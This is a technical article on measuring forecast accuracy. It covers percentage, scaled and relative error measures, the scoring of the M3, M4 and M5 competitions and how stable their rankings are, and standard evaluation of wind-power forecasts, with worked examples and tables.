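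They also tried pooling the horizons by dividing the sum of a method's absolute errors across all horizons by the same sum for the naive forecast. On annual data, only 0.3% of these pooled ratios were below 0.01 or above 10, against more than 2% at single horizons. But the pooled ratios were a poor guide to short-range accuracy. Rankings from pooled errors in a subsample had a correlation of 0.51 with the one-step ranking on the full sample, compared with 0.77 for rankings from one-step errors. For the longest horizon, the two were about equally good (0.69 and 0.65). The large errors at long horizons would produce this pattern if they dominated the pooled sum.

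### Why the number of measures kept growing

A survey from the business school INSEAD, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, judged all the major measures by two statistical criteria and two that concern users. It too concluded that no measure is superior to all the others. It preferred MSE and a "symmetric" version of MAPE for reporting the results of one method, and the difference between MAPEs for comparing a method with a benchmark. Its preferred benchmark was Naive 2, the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data. None of these preferences matches Armstrong and Collopy's, although the purposes were not quite the same.

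Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, traces the growing number of error measures. In the forecasting literature, a 1995 review listed 14 accuracy measures, a 2006 review 17 commonly used ones, a 2013 survey more than 20, and a 2015 study of air-quality forecasting 24. Botchkarev's own classification covers more than 40. He notes the paradox that the search for a single best measure keeps producing new ones.

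His classification also shows why there are so many measures. Most combine three choices: how to measure the distance between forecast and outcome, what to divide it by, and how to average the results. A forecaster could take absolute or squared errors, then leave them unscaled or divide them by the outcome, the average of outcome and forecast, the naive forecast's error or the naive forecast's past MAE, and finally use an ordinary mean, a median or a geometric mean. That gives 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 combinations. About ten duplicate others, because squaring the errors and taking the root at the end changes nothing with a geometric mean and almost nothing with a median. That leaves about 20 different measures, not counting ranks, weights and special-purpose designs such as GFESM, which economists built to rank forecasts consistently in levels and growth rates.

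Most forecasters use only a few of them. Botchkarev collected four surveys that asked about preferences, with these shares in per cent:

| Survey | MSE or RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 34 | 18 | 15 |
| 1995 | 10 | 25 | 52 |
| 2006 | 6 | 20 | 45 |
| 2007 | 9 | 36 | 44 |

He warns that the surveys differed in their respondents and in whether people could choose several measures, so only the broad trend is informative. The 145 experts in the 1982 survey included academics, who liked RMSE even more than practitioners did, so part of the apparent collapse in RMSE's popularity may come from who answered. MAPE kept a large lead in the later surveys despite the known faults of percentage errors.

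### The third competition and a "symmetric" percentage

Makridakis and Hibon (2000), in *The M3-Competition*, report the third contest. Its 3,003 series, according to the International Institute of Forecasters, included 1,428 monthly and 645 yearly ones. The organisers used the median relative error and the symmetric percentage error, as both a mean (sMAPE) and a median, along with average ranks and the percentage of wins. They favoured sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of forecast and outcome:

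sMAPE = 100 × the average of |error| / ((|forecast| + |outcome|) / 2)

sMAPE is symmetric in that swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. But for the same outcome, it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, as Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40% and a forecast of 50 scores 67%, whereas MAPE gives both 50%.

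For the fair die from the first section, MAPE favoured a forecast of 2, well below the average roll of 3.5. Under sMAPE, the best forecast is 4, with an expected score of 46%, compared with 47% for 3.5 and 60% for 2. So sMAPE overcorrects, at least for the die. It also fails for slow-selling products, because on a day without sales every positive forecast scores 200%, whether it was for one unit or a thousand.

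Theta, which combines a long-run trend line with exponential smoothing, had the best sMAPE in M3. In R-bloggers' *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*, Rob Hyndman recalculated its score from the published forecasts and got 12.76, not the official 13.01. He did not know why the two differed. The MAPE of the same forecasts was 17.42, so readers comparing percentage errors across papers need to know which measure each paper used.

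### Three ordinary series that break most measures

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler recommended none of the measures from the first competition or M3. To show why, they ran four simple methods (the historical mean, the naive forecast, and exponential smoothing with and without a trend) on three real series. They then calculated the measures that earlier authors had recommended for comparisons across series, and many of the results were infinite or undefined.

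One of the series was the monthly return on Walt Disney shares, which is sometimes exactly zero and often negative. A zero return makes the percentage error infinite. Negative values could make sMAPE negative, because the version they used added the forecast and the outcome without taking absolute values. Another series was the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. Some months had no sales, and if the forecast is also zero, the percentage error is zero divided by zero.

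The remaining series, N0472 from M3, has no zeros, but some of its consecutive values are equal, which makes relative errors fail as described in the first section. Hyndman and Koehler stressed that none of the three series is unusual, since sales of slow-moving products often contain zeros and many other series contain negative values.

MASE was the only measure in Hyndman and Koehler's comparison that they could use on all three series. MAE and RMSE are also finite on each series, but averaging an error in containers with an error in log returns would be meaningless. Hyndman and Koehler excluded ranks and the percentage of wins because neither shows how large the errors are. They considered MASE the best available measure and proposed that scaled errors become the standard.

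MASE divides a forecast's error by the naive forecast's one-step MAE on past data, even when the forecast is for 18 months ahead. Dividing by the naive forecast's error at the same horizon would make the comparison more direct, but a contest with only one origin gives each series a single error per horizon. If the naive forecast happens to be exactly right at that horizon, the divisor is zero. The past data usually contain dozens of one-step errors, and their mean absolute value is hardly ever zero.

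### Reading a MASE above 1

Because of this choice, MASE has no fixed value that marks a forecast as good enough. Hyndman and Koehler plotted the MASE of four methods at each horizon on the M3 data, and explained that a value of 2 means the errors are, on average, about twice as large as the naive forecast's past one-step errors. It does not mean that the naive forecast would have done better at that horizon.

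Suppose the naive forecast's past one-step MAE on a yearly series is 10. Six years ahead, a model has an MAE of 24 and the naive forecast has an MAE of 32. Dividing by 10 gives MASEs of 2.4 and 3.2. The model's MASE is far above 1, but its MAE is still a quarter lower than the naive forecast's.

A MASE below 1 does not prove that a model beats the naive forecast either, even one step ahead, because the test period may be calmer than the past. If the naive forecast's MAE falls from 10 in the past data to 6 in the test period, a model with an MAE of 8 has a MASE of 0.8, but its MAE is a third higher than the naive forecast's. It is safer to report the naive forecast's MASE next to the model's at each horizon. On any one series, both are divided by the same number, so their ratio equals the ratio of their MAEs.

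In a January 2026 blog post, Hyndman considered whether the divisor should be recalculated at every rolling origin. Recalculating uses all the data available at each origin, but it means that an error of 10 units can count for more in March than in April. Keeping the divisor fixed avoids this, but the series may change over a long test and leave the divisor out of date.

### How to average ratios

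Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to how MASE combines series. They show that, for forecasts at a constant horizon from rolling origins, MASE is a weighted arithmetic mean of the ratios between the method's MAE and the benchmark's MAE on each series. Each ratio is weighted by the number of forecasts for that series.

Suppose a method halves the benchmark's MAE on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which appears to show that the benchmark is better. Now make the method the benchmark. The ratios become 2 and 0.5, the mean is again 1.25, and the original benchmark looks worse. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that the arithmetic mean favours whichever forecast is in the divisor. They propose the geometric mean instead:

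AvgRelMAE = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ)^(1/m)

Here r is the ratio of MAEs on each of the m series. If the series have different numbers of forecasts, each ratio is weighted by the number of forecasts in its series. If the ratios are 0.5 and 2, their product is 1, so the result is also 1, whichever forecast is the benchmark.

Whether 1 is the right answer depends on what the average is for. If the benchmark has an MAE of 10 on both series, the method has 5 on one and 20 on the other, for a total of 25 against 20. A firm that loses the same amount per unit of error on both products is 25% worse off with the method, as the arithmetic mean indicates. The geometric mean instead measures the typical proportional change. Armstrong and Collopy had already criticised relative errors in general as a poor basis for managers' decisions, because cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting one from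 10 to 5. The alleged bias towards the benchmark also matters less when two models' errors are divided by the same figure from past data, since neither model affects that figure.

Davydenko and Fildes's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the divisor can be very small, especially in short series. If 99 series have a scaled error of 1 and one has a scaled error of 100 because its past was almost flat, that one series nearly doubles the average, to 1.99. The geometric mean for the same hundred series is 1.05.

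They tested the measures on 6,882 monthly forecasts, all one month ahead, for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software produced a statistical forecast, and managers changed it in 69% of cases. The test was meant to show whether the managers' changes helped.

| Measure | Statistical forecast | After managers' changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
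| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| MAE divided by mean sales | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The managers' changes made the forecasts considerably worse as measured by MAPE, but cut the error by 10% as measured by the geometric mean. The gap comes mostly from upward changes, which raised MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5% while AvgRelMAE improved slightly, to 0.96. When managers raised a forecast and demand turned out low, a large error was divided by a small outcome, giving a very large percentage. When demand turned out high, the improvement was divided by a large outcome and counted for little. Downward changes had the opposite pattern, and MAPE exaggerated their benefits.

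The geometric mean has weaknesses too. It breaks down if a method or the benchmark has an MAE of zero on any series. It also needs several errors per series, because with only one each it becomes Armstrong and Collopy's GMRAE, which can favour a method with many tiny errors and a few huge ones. Davydenko and Fildes give an example with two methods whose errors have the same variance, one with normal errors and one with heavy-tailed errors. The two methods have the same RMSE by construction, but the heavy-tailed method's MAE is 0.80 times the other's, and its GMRAE is 0.69.

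In their experiments, this bias became negligible once each series had more than four errors. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set out the procedure for any horizon h, using the test-period MAEs of the method and the benchmark at that horizon. A result above 1 then does mean that the method was typically worse than the benchmark at that horizon. But a contest with a single origin provides only one error per series and horizon, so calculating an AvgRelMAE for each horizon requires rolling origins.

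### A defence of MASE from statistical testing

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE on different grounds. Forecasters often use the Diebold-Mariano test to check whether one forecast is significantly better than another. The test averages the difference between the two forecasts' losses across periods, then divides that average by an estimate of its standard deviation. If the forecasts are equally good, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, but only if the losses have a finite mean and variance.

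Squared and absolute errors normally meet this condition. Scaled errors do too, because within one series scaling divides every error by the same number. Percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast may not, because their divisors can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Franses used simulated data to check how the usual test for a difference in accuracy behaves under six kinds of loss. The simulated series depended equally on two variables, and each of two models used only one of them, so the models were equally good. He made 1,000 one-step forecasts with each model, calculated the test under each loss, and repeated this 10,000 times. For squared, absolute and scaled errors, the test results followed the normal distribution. For the other three, their distribution was far from normal and varied with the averages of the two variables. A forecaster who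 ran the usual test on percentage errors could therefore find a significant difference where there was none, or miss a real one.

The simulations cover one series at a time and one step ahead, where MASE and MAE give exactly the same test result. They therefore support MAE as much as MASE, and they don't address Davydenko and Fildes's objections, which are about averaging across series.

### The combined score of M4

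The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. Its organisers did not choose between percentage and scaled errors. They calculated the average sMAPE and the average MASE of each method over all the series and horizons, divided each by the corresponding average for Naive 2, and took the mean of the two ratios:

Combined score = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

Naive 2 scores exactly 1, and lower scores are better. Any flaw in sMAPE or MASE carries over into the score, including sMAPE's asymmetry and MASE's small divisors.

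The benchmark's scores also determine how much weight the formula gives each measure. If Naive 2 has an sMAPE of 14 and a MASE of 2, a difference of 0.1 in MASE counts as much as a difference of 0.7 in sMAPE. For example, method A might score 12.0 on sMAPE and 1.80 on MASE, and method B 12.6 and 1.70. A is better on sMAPE and B on MASE, and B has the better combined score, 0.875 against 0.879. If the benchmark had instead scored 12 and 2.4, A would have had the better combined score, again by 0.875 to 0.879. The choice of benchmark can therefore change which method ranks first on the combined score, though it can't change their order on either measure alone.

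The next contest, M5, replaced the pair with a single weighted score based on squared errors.

### Do the measures agree when there is enough data?

Much of this argument would matter little if all reasonable measures picked the same method in a large enough sample. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) state in *ModelRadar* that most of them do.

Armstrong and Collopy's data give partial support. With 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings from two different measures was 0.34, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE was negative, at −0.31. With all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68 and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE rose to 0.79. GMRAE and the median percentage error gave almost the same rankings, with a correlation of 0.97, but Percent Better had correlations of only 0.29 to 0.58 with the other five measures.

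In *The M3 Competition*, Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) found a significant relationship among the accuracy measures, but related measures can still disagree on the winner. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared machine-learning methods with older statistical ones on 1,045 monthly M3 series and found the statistical methods more accurate on both of their measures at every horizon. Machine learning has since done much better on larger collections, including M5, but the 2018 study shows that the choice of measure matters little when one group is far ahead.

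The most direct test is *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), in which Koutsandreas and colleagues compared average ranks on a large scale. The discrepancies between measures were small, especially between measures of the same family, such as two percentage measures or two scaled ones.

Some of that agreement is automatic. When a forecaster ranks the methods on each series before averaging, MAE, MASE and the ratio of a method's MAE to a benchmark's give the same ranks, because on any one series they differ only by a constant factor. Ranking also limits the influence of any single series with huge errors, the problem that made RMSE so erratic in the first competition. Measures that produce similar average ranks can therefore still produce very different average scores.

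More data removes only the disagreement between measures that comes from chance. If two measures favour different forecasts, a larger sample makes the difference between them clearer. For the 412 household products, MAPE and AvgRelMAE led to opposite conclusions about the managers even with 4,779 changed forecasts, because the errors from upward changes were largest when demand was low. The measures are less likely to disagree on economic and industrial series like most of those in the M-competitions, where values are rarely near zero.

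Even if every measure ranked the methods the same way on pooled errors, a different method could be best at a given horizon. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 24 methods and found that the neural network NHITS had the best overall score, but it outperformed the classical methods only at longer horizons, not at one step ahead.

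## The M5 retail competition: one weighted score for thousands of series

The M5 organisers ranked every team by a single number, the weighted root mean squared scaled error (WRMSSE). It divides each series' squared errors by a value calculated from that series' past, weights the series by dollar sales, and averages over twelve levels of detail, from one product in one shop up to the whole company.

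### The task

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data, which are daily unit sales of 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from January 2011. On the data-science platform Kaggle, 5,507 teams forecast sales for the 28 days from 23 May to 19 June 2016, all from a single origin.

Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 combinations of product and store. The organisers added these up to get forecasts for stores, states, departments, categories, various combinations of these, and the company as a whole. This gave 42,840 series at twelve levels.

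Most of the product-store series contain many days without sales. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) reports that about 60% of daily values are zero, counting from each product's first sale. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) classifies 73% of the series as intermittent, meaning that sales are infrequent but fairly steady in size, and reports that about three quarters of the values in those series are zero.

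### Building the score

The calculation starts with one series, such as one brand of crackers in one store. The organisers average the squared errors over the 28 days, which pools the horizons. They divide this by the mean squared error of the one-day-ahead naive forecast on the past data, counted from the first sale, and take the square root:

RMSSE = √(MSE over the 28 days / average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the past data)

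RMSSE is the squared counterpart of MASE. The organisers then weight each series by its share of the company's dollar sales in the last 28 days before the origin. A product that sold nothing in those four weeks has a weight of zero, however well it sold before. Within each level the shares add up to 1, and the final score is the plain average of the twelve levels:

WRMSSE = (1/12) × the sum over all series of (dollar share × RMSSE)

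The single series for total company sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine levels above individual products contain only 154 series but carry three quarters of the weight.

### Two products, worked through

Suppose a shop sells only bread, at $1, and batteries, at $4. Over the past four days it sold 10, 14, 10 and 14 loaves, and 2, 0, 2 and 0 packs of batteries. Bread brought in $48 and batteries $16, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The naive forecast would have missed bread sales by 4 every day, battery sales by 2, and total units (12, 14, 12 and 14) by 2.

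Over the next two days, the shop sells 12 loaves each day. It sells no packs of batteries on the first day and two on the second. Model X forecasts 11 loaves each day, and model Y forecasts 10 and then 14. Both forecast one pack of batteries each day.

| Series | Errors of X | RMSSE of X | Errors of Y | RMSSE of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bread | −1, −1 | 0.25 | −2, +2 | 0.50 |
| Batteries | +1, −1 | 0.50 | +1, −1 | 0.50 |
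| Total units | 0, −2 | 0.71 | −1, +1 | 0.50 |

At the product level, X scores 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.31 and Y scores 0.50. At the total level, X scores 0.71 and Y scores 0.50. Averaging the two levels gives 0.51 for X and 0.50 for Y, so Y wins, although its bread errors are twice as large as X's and its battery forecasts are the same. Y wins because its bread errors happen to offset part of its battery errors when the two are added.

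Small changes to the scoring would reverse this result. X would win by 0.49 to 0.50 if all three series had equal weight. If the score used absolute errors instead of squared ones, the two models would tie on the total and X would win overall, by 0.41 to 0.50. X would also win if only the product level counted.

### Why the organisers squared the errors

Because the median of a slow seller's daily sales is often zero, absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts of zero. Makridakis and colleagues wanted forecasts of average sales, so they squared the errors. Squaring also suits a contest that adds forecasts up, because forecasting zero for the slow sellers would have made the forecasts for whole departments far too low.

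In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) multiplied all of a team's forecasts by one constant and searched between 0 and 2 for the constant that gave the lowest error. Under sMAPE, which is the wrong measure for this data, the best constant at the product-store level was 0 for every team they tested, so the lowest error came from forecasting zero sales for every product.

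They also ranked the 50 best teams under other measures. Replacing squared errors with absolute ones, but keeping the divisor and the dollar weights, gave a rank correlation of 0.93 with the official ranking. Keeping RMSSE but dropping the dollar weights gave 0.73, and a dollar-weighted MAE with no divisor gave 0.50. So squaring seems to have mattered least. But these teams had all built their forecasts for a squared measure. If the organisers had announced an absolute one, many would probably have submitted lower forecasts, and the comparison can't show who would have won.

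### How the levels decided the ranking

Total sales follow a strong weekly cycle, so repeating yesterday's value forecasts them poorly. This makes the divisor large at the higher levels, and a good model can score very low there. The winner, a student who averaged several machine-learning models, scored 0.199 on total sales and 0.884 at the product-store level.

Among the top 50 teams, scores ranged from 0.162 to 0.359 on total sales but only from 0.875 to 0.912 at the product-store level. Each level has the same weight in the average, but levels where scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. The runner-up had the best score of the 50 at four of the more aggregated levels but ranked 48th or 49th at each of the three product levels.

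Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the top 50 on every series separately and averaged the ranks, so that each series counted equally. On this measure the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th. In M4, the five most accurate methods had also been the top five on average rank. The M5 winner beat the best benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, by 22% on the full score but by only about 3% at the product-store level, so a planner who restocks individual shelves would have gained much less than 22%.

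More recent work also finds that a model's results can differ between the aggregate and the individual series. *AME-TS* (2026) reports a model with a WRMSSE of 0.506, which is 2.7% lower than the M5 winner's 0.520 overall but 13% to 22% lower at the item level. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, a simple baseline that adjusts last year's value for recent momentum came first on M5's total sales and last on the individual series.

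Some papers modify the M5 score. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses RMSSE at each level but drops the revenue weights, because a carmaker plans production in vehicles rather than dollars. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) reports the product-store level and the chain total separately, alongside the average over all levels, so readers can see which level a gain comes from.

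### Would other products have produced the same ranking?

Hewamalage and colleagues tested how far the M5 ranking depended on which series it included. They divided the 30,490 product-store series into two halves, added each half up to the higher levels, and ranked the same teams on both. They repeated this for 76 splits and called the average rank correlation "rank stability".

| Measure | Top 5 teams | Top 50 teams |
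| --- | --- | --- |
| WRMSSE | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE, levels averaged, no dollar weights | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dollar-weighted MAE | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| RMSSE, all series counted equally | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The order of the top five still changed a lot under WRMSSE, even though each half contained more than 15,000 series. Counting all series equally makes the ranking almost perfectly stable, but the company total is then one of 42,840 series and has almost no influence, so a retailer that cares about total sales can't use that version.

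The disagreement between levels causes part of the instability. For the top 50 under WRMSSE, stability was 0.93 at each of the three product levels and between 0.60 and 0.80 at the other levels. The combined score had a stability of 0.56, lower than at any single level.

Hewamalage and colleagues tested a version of the score with only the top and bottom levels, varying the weight on the top one. With a weight of about 0.05, the ranking of the 50 teams was nearly as stable as with the bottom level alone, although total sales would still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product-store series.

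Forecasts at the upper levels are unstable because small shared errors accumulate when thousands of forecasts are added together. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, point out that teams trained their models to reduce the error on each series and ignored the correlations between those errors. Suppose 30,490 errors each have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 175. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the sum has a standard deviation of about 3,050. Bad weather that slightly lowers sales of everything can therefore strongly affect the score on total sales while hardly changing the score of any single product.

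### The first fortnight and the second

Hewamalage and colleagues then kept all the series and divided the 28 test days into the first 14 and the last 14. Under WRMSSE, the correlation between the top 50 teams' rankings in the two halves was −0.14. For the other eight measures, the correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.10.

The negative correlation is hard to distinguish from no relationship, because chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.14 between two unrelated rankings of 50 teams. They read it as a sign that the teams that did better in the first fortnight did worse in the second, which is probably too strong.

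The choice of teams also pushes the correlation down. The 50 were the best of 5,507 over the full 28 days, so a team with a poor first fortnight could be among them only if its second was good. If nine models had every combination of the error scores 1, 2 and 3 in the two halves, the correlation between halves would be zero. Among the six with a total of 4 or less, it would be −0.5. The real effect is probably smaller, but the correlation over all the teams might well have been positive.

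Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause of the low correlation. All the forecasts had the same origin, so the first fortnight was also horizons 1 to 14, and the second was horizons 15 to 28. Some models may be better at short range and others at long range. The calendar may also have mattered, since Memorial Day fell in the first fortnight and Ramadan began on the first day of the second. Separating the two explanations would take forecasts of the same fortnight from two origins, one immediately before it and one two weeks earlier.

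Some evidence suggests that horizon was not the main cause. Makridakis and colleagues found that the top 50 teams' errors stayed fairly constant over the 28 days at most levels and grew clearly only at the three product levels. Yet the two fortnights agreed best at those three levels, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 under WRMSSE. At the upper levels, where the errors hardly grew, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.39. This evidence is not conclusive, because models can change rank while their average error stays the same.

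### What one 28-day window can show

Ma and Fildes provide better evidence because they compared models over five consecutive 28-day windows, the last of which was the M5 test period. Every window covers horizons 1 to 28, so any change in ranking between windows must come from the period, not the horizon.

They built several models with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees and that most of the leading teams used. The recursive model feeds its forecast for one day into the forecast for the next, while the direct model forecasts all 28 days without using recent sales in this way. The store-department model forecasts sales for each department in each store, then divides them among products according to recent shares. They also ran the winner's own code. The WRMSSE over all levels was:

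| Window | Recursive | Direct | Store-department | M5 winner's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.617 |
| 2 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.518 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.634 |
| 5 (M5 test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.518 |

The store-department model beat the winner's code in the first four windows, once by only 0.001, but lost in the fifth, which decided the ranking. The direct model was the worst of the four models in window 4 and the best in window 5. Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". The fourth-placed team, whose method had done badly in most of the earlier windows, was surprised by its place.

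The official scores of the top five teams were 0.520, 0.528, 0.536, 0.536 and 0.536. These gaps are tiny compared with how much a single model's score varies between windows, so the teams' order is a poor guide to which method a retailer should use next month.

Broader conclusions are safer. The top 50 teams all beat the best benchmark by at least 14%, and nearly all those that described their methods used machine learning. At the product-store level, Ma and Fildes's recursive model beat the simpler regression models in all five windows. Hewamalage and colleagues expect conclusions about families of models, such as decision trees, to hold.

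Ma and Fildes recommend that future contests use several rolling test windows. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) does something similar on the M5 test days, with 15 origins and forecasts up to 14 days ahead. Most days have forecasts at several horizons, which helps to separate the effect of horizon from calendar effects. But all the forecasts fall within the same four weeks of sales, so an unusual month would still affect the results from every origin.

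## Wind power: a minimum set of measures at every horizon

The M5 organisers combined 28 horizons and 42,840 series into one score. Fifteen years earlier, a group of wind-power forecasters had chosen to report a few simple measures separately at every horizon. One model can serve grid operators well and traders badly, because operators need forecasts for the next few hours to decide how much backup generation to keep ready, while traders typically sell a wind farm's output the day before.

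The group belonged to Anemos, a European Union research project on short-term wind-power forecasting. The project reviewed about 150 references. The literature had no agreed way of measuring errors, so readers could rarely compare the published accuracy of two systems. Madsen, Pinson and colleagues (2005) proposed a standard protocol in *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models*, and the project used it to evaluate more than ten forecasting systems.

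### What the protocol requires

Madsen and colleagues divide every error by the farm's installed capacity, the most power it can produce. An error of 2 MW at a 20 MW farm therefore counts as 10%. At each horizon h, they ask forecasters to report:

- Normalised bias: NBIAS(h) = bias at horizon h / capacity
- Normalised MAE: NMAE(h) = MAE at horizon h / capacity
- Normalised RMSE: NRMSE(h) = RMSE at horizon h / capacity

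Forecast errors can be divided by quantities other than capacity, and solar forecasters have debated the alternatives at length. At a single farm, the choice of divisor doesn't change the ranking of models or the shape of the error curve across horizons, because capacity stays the same.

Forecasters must also report the percentage improvement over a reference forecast, known as a skill score. They must calculate every measure on a test period that they did not use to build the model. They must also describe the operational framework, meaning the conditions under which the system runs, such as how often it issues forecasts and which data reach it in time.

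Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019) wrote the *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* for the wind research programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA). They describe trials in which several companies compete for a forecasting contract. If nobody enforces the delivery times, a company can lower its MAE and RMSE by submitting its forecast late, using newer data, or even by waiting until the outcome is known. Möhrlen and colleagues write that this is not uncommon where the rules allow it. If the rules set no penalty for a missing forecast, a company can also lower both measures by skipping the days that look hard to forecast.

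### What each of the three measures reveals

Bias is the only one of the three that shows whether forecasts run too high or too low, but it measures nothing else. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts* (2020), Messner, Pinson and colleagues compare two forecasts of the same output. One has almost no correlation with the output, yet its bias is only 1% of capacity. The other follows every rise and fall exactly but is always 20% of capacity too low. The second is much more useful, because adding 20% of capacity makes it perfect. Messner and colleagues therefore treat a low bias as necessary for a good forecast but not as a measure of its quality.

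The RMSE is more sensitive than the MAE to rare large errors, which wind farms are prone to because turbines shut down in very strong winds to protect themselves. Suppose one forecast is always wrong by 10% of capacity, while another is wrong by 5% in nine hours out of ten and by 55% in the tenth, when a storm stops the turbines. Both have an MAE of 10%, but the RMSE is 10% for the first and 18% for the second.

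RMSE includes bias, since the MSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, but a bias can be hard to see in it. If the RMSE is 16% of capacity and the bias is 5%, removing the bias lowers the RMSE only to 15.2%. Yet a trader who oversells by an average of 5% of capacity per hour will be short of power over the whole year.

### An Irish wind farm

Madsen and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on a wind farm in Ireland. The forecasting system's average error one day ahead was 13% of the farm's capacity. The system did about 10% worse than the naive forecast at the first step, but up to almost 55% better at later steps.

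The negative figure means that someone who needed only the next hour's output would have done better by using the last measurement as the forecast. Wind usually changes little in an hour, and the weather forecasts that such systems rely on are often several hours old. A single improvement figure for all horizons would probably have hidden this weakness, because the larger errors at long horizons dominate a pooled score.

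They also plotted histograms of the errors. One hour ahead, the error was below 7.5% of capacity 68% of the time, and the largest errors, of about 17.5%, occurred 3% of the time. At 24 hours, the error was below 7.5% only 24% of the time. These percentages are more useful than the MAE to an operator who can absorb errors of up to 7.5% of capacity.

The 24% share of errors below 7.5% of capacity is surprisingly low for an MAE of 13%. If the errors were unbiased and normally distributed, the share would be about 35%. Either the errors were biased or clustered at moderate sizes, or the two figures describe somewhat different samples. The MAE alone is not enough to work out the 24%.

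### Why beating the naive forecast is not enough

The naive forecast is hard to beat one hour ahead but easy to beat two days ahead, because the latest output is by then almost no help in predicting the outcome. At two days, the naive forecast's MSE is twice that of the mean forecast, for the reason given in the second section. A forecaster who ignores the weather and always predicts the farm's average output would therefore show a 29% improvement in RMSE over the naive forecast.

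At a horizon where the correlation between present and future output has fallen to zero, the Irish farm's 55% improvement over the naive forecast would be only a 36% improvement over the mean forecast if it refers to RMSE. If it refers to MSE, the improvement over the mean forecast would be 10%.

Madsen and colleagues therefore use as their reference the blend of the naive and mean forecasts described in the second section, which gives the latest output less weight as its correlation with the outcome falls. Torben Nielsen, Joensen and colleagues proposed this reference for wind power in a 1999 paper, reprinted in Joensen's *Short-Term Wind Power Prediction* (2002). They tested it on half-hourly output from a 32-turbine farm at Hollandsbjerg in Denmark. Up to about three hours ahead, the blend's RMSE was almost the same as the naive forecast's. Beyond 24 hours it was close to the mean forecast's,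 and in between it was clearly lower than both.

The correlation half an hour ahead was 0.968 in both a summer and a winter sample. At first, each further half hour multiplied it by roughly 0.968, but at longer horizons in summer it rose and fell in a daily cycle, because Danish winds follow the time of day more closely in summer. Nielsen, Joensen and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the correlation at every horizon from the farm's own data.

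The constant factor of 0.968 is still good enough to show how much the reference matters. If the correlation did shrink at that rate, the blend itself would have these improvements in RMSE over the two simpler forecasts:

| Horizon | Correlation | Improvement over the naive forecast | Improvement over the mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 0.94 | 2% | 65% |
| 3 hours | 0.82 | 5% | 43% |
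| 12 hours | 0.46 | 15% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 0.21 | 22% | 2% |
| 48 hours | 0.04 | 28% | 0% |

The blend needs only past output, so a forecaster could get every percentage in the table without a weather forecast. A model reported to improve on the naive forecast by 25% two days ahead would be worse than the blend at this farm.

The blend's average and correlations should come from data before the test period, since otherwise the reference uses information from the period it is tested on. Its weights minimise squared error, so it is harder to beat on RMSE than on MAE, where a forecast closer to the median would usually do better. When a fault stops the turbines or a grid operator orders the farm to cut its output, the measured power stays constant. This gives an unfair advantage to any reference that uses the latest output, including the blend and the naive forecast. Möhrlen and colleagues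 recommend removing such periods for both the model and the reference.

### Two Danish farms with similar weather

Dividing errors by capacity adjusts for the size of a wind farm, but comparisons between farms can still mislead. Madsen and colleagues found that the normalised MAE of one model differed by 20% between two Danish farms with similar weather. The model was the same, so the gap reflects the sites. Hills, turbine layout and the usual wind speed can all make a farm harder to forecast. Wind speed matters because output rises steeply at moderate speeds, where a small error in the wind forecast becomes a large error in power, and is flat in very light and strong winds.

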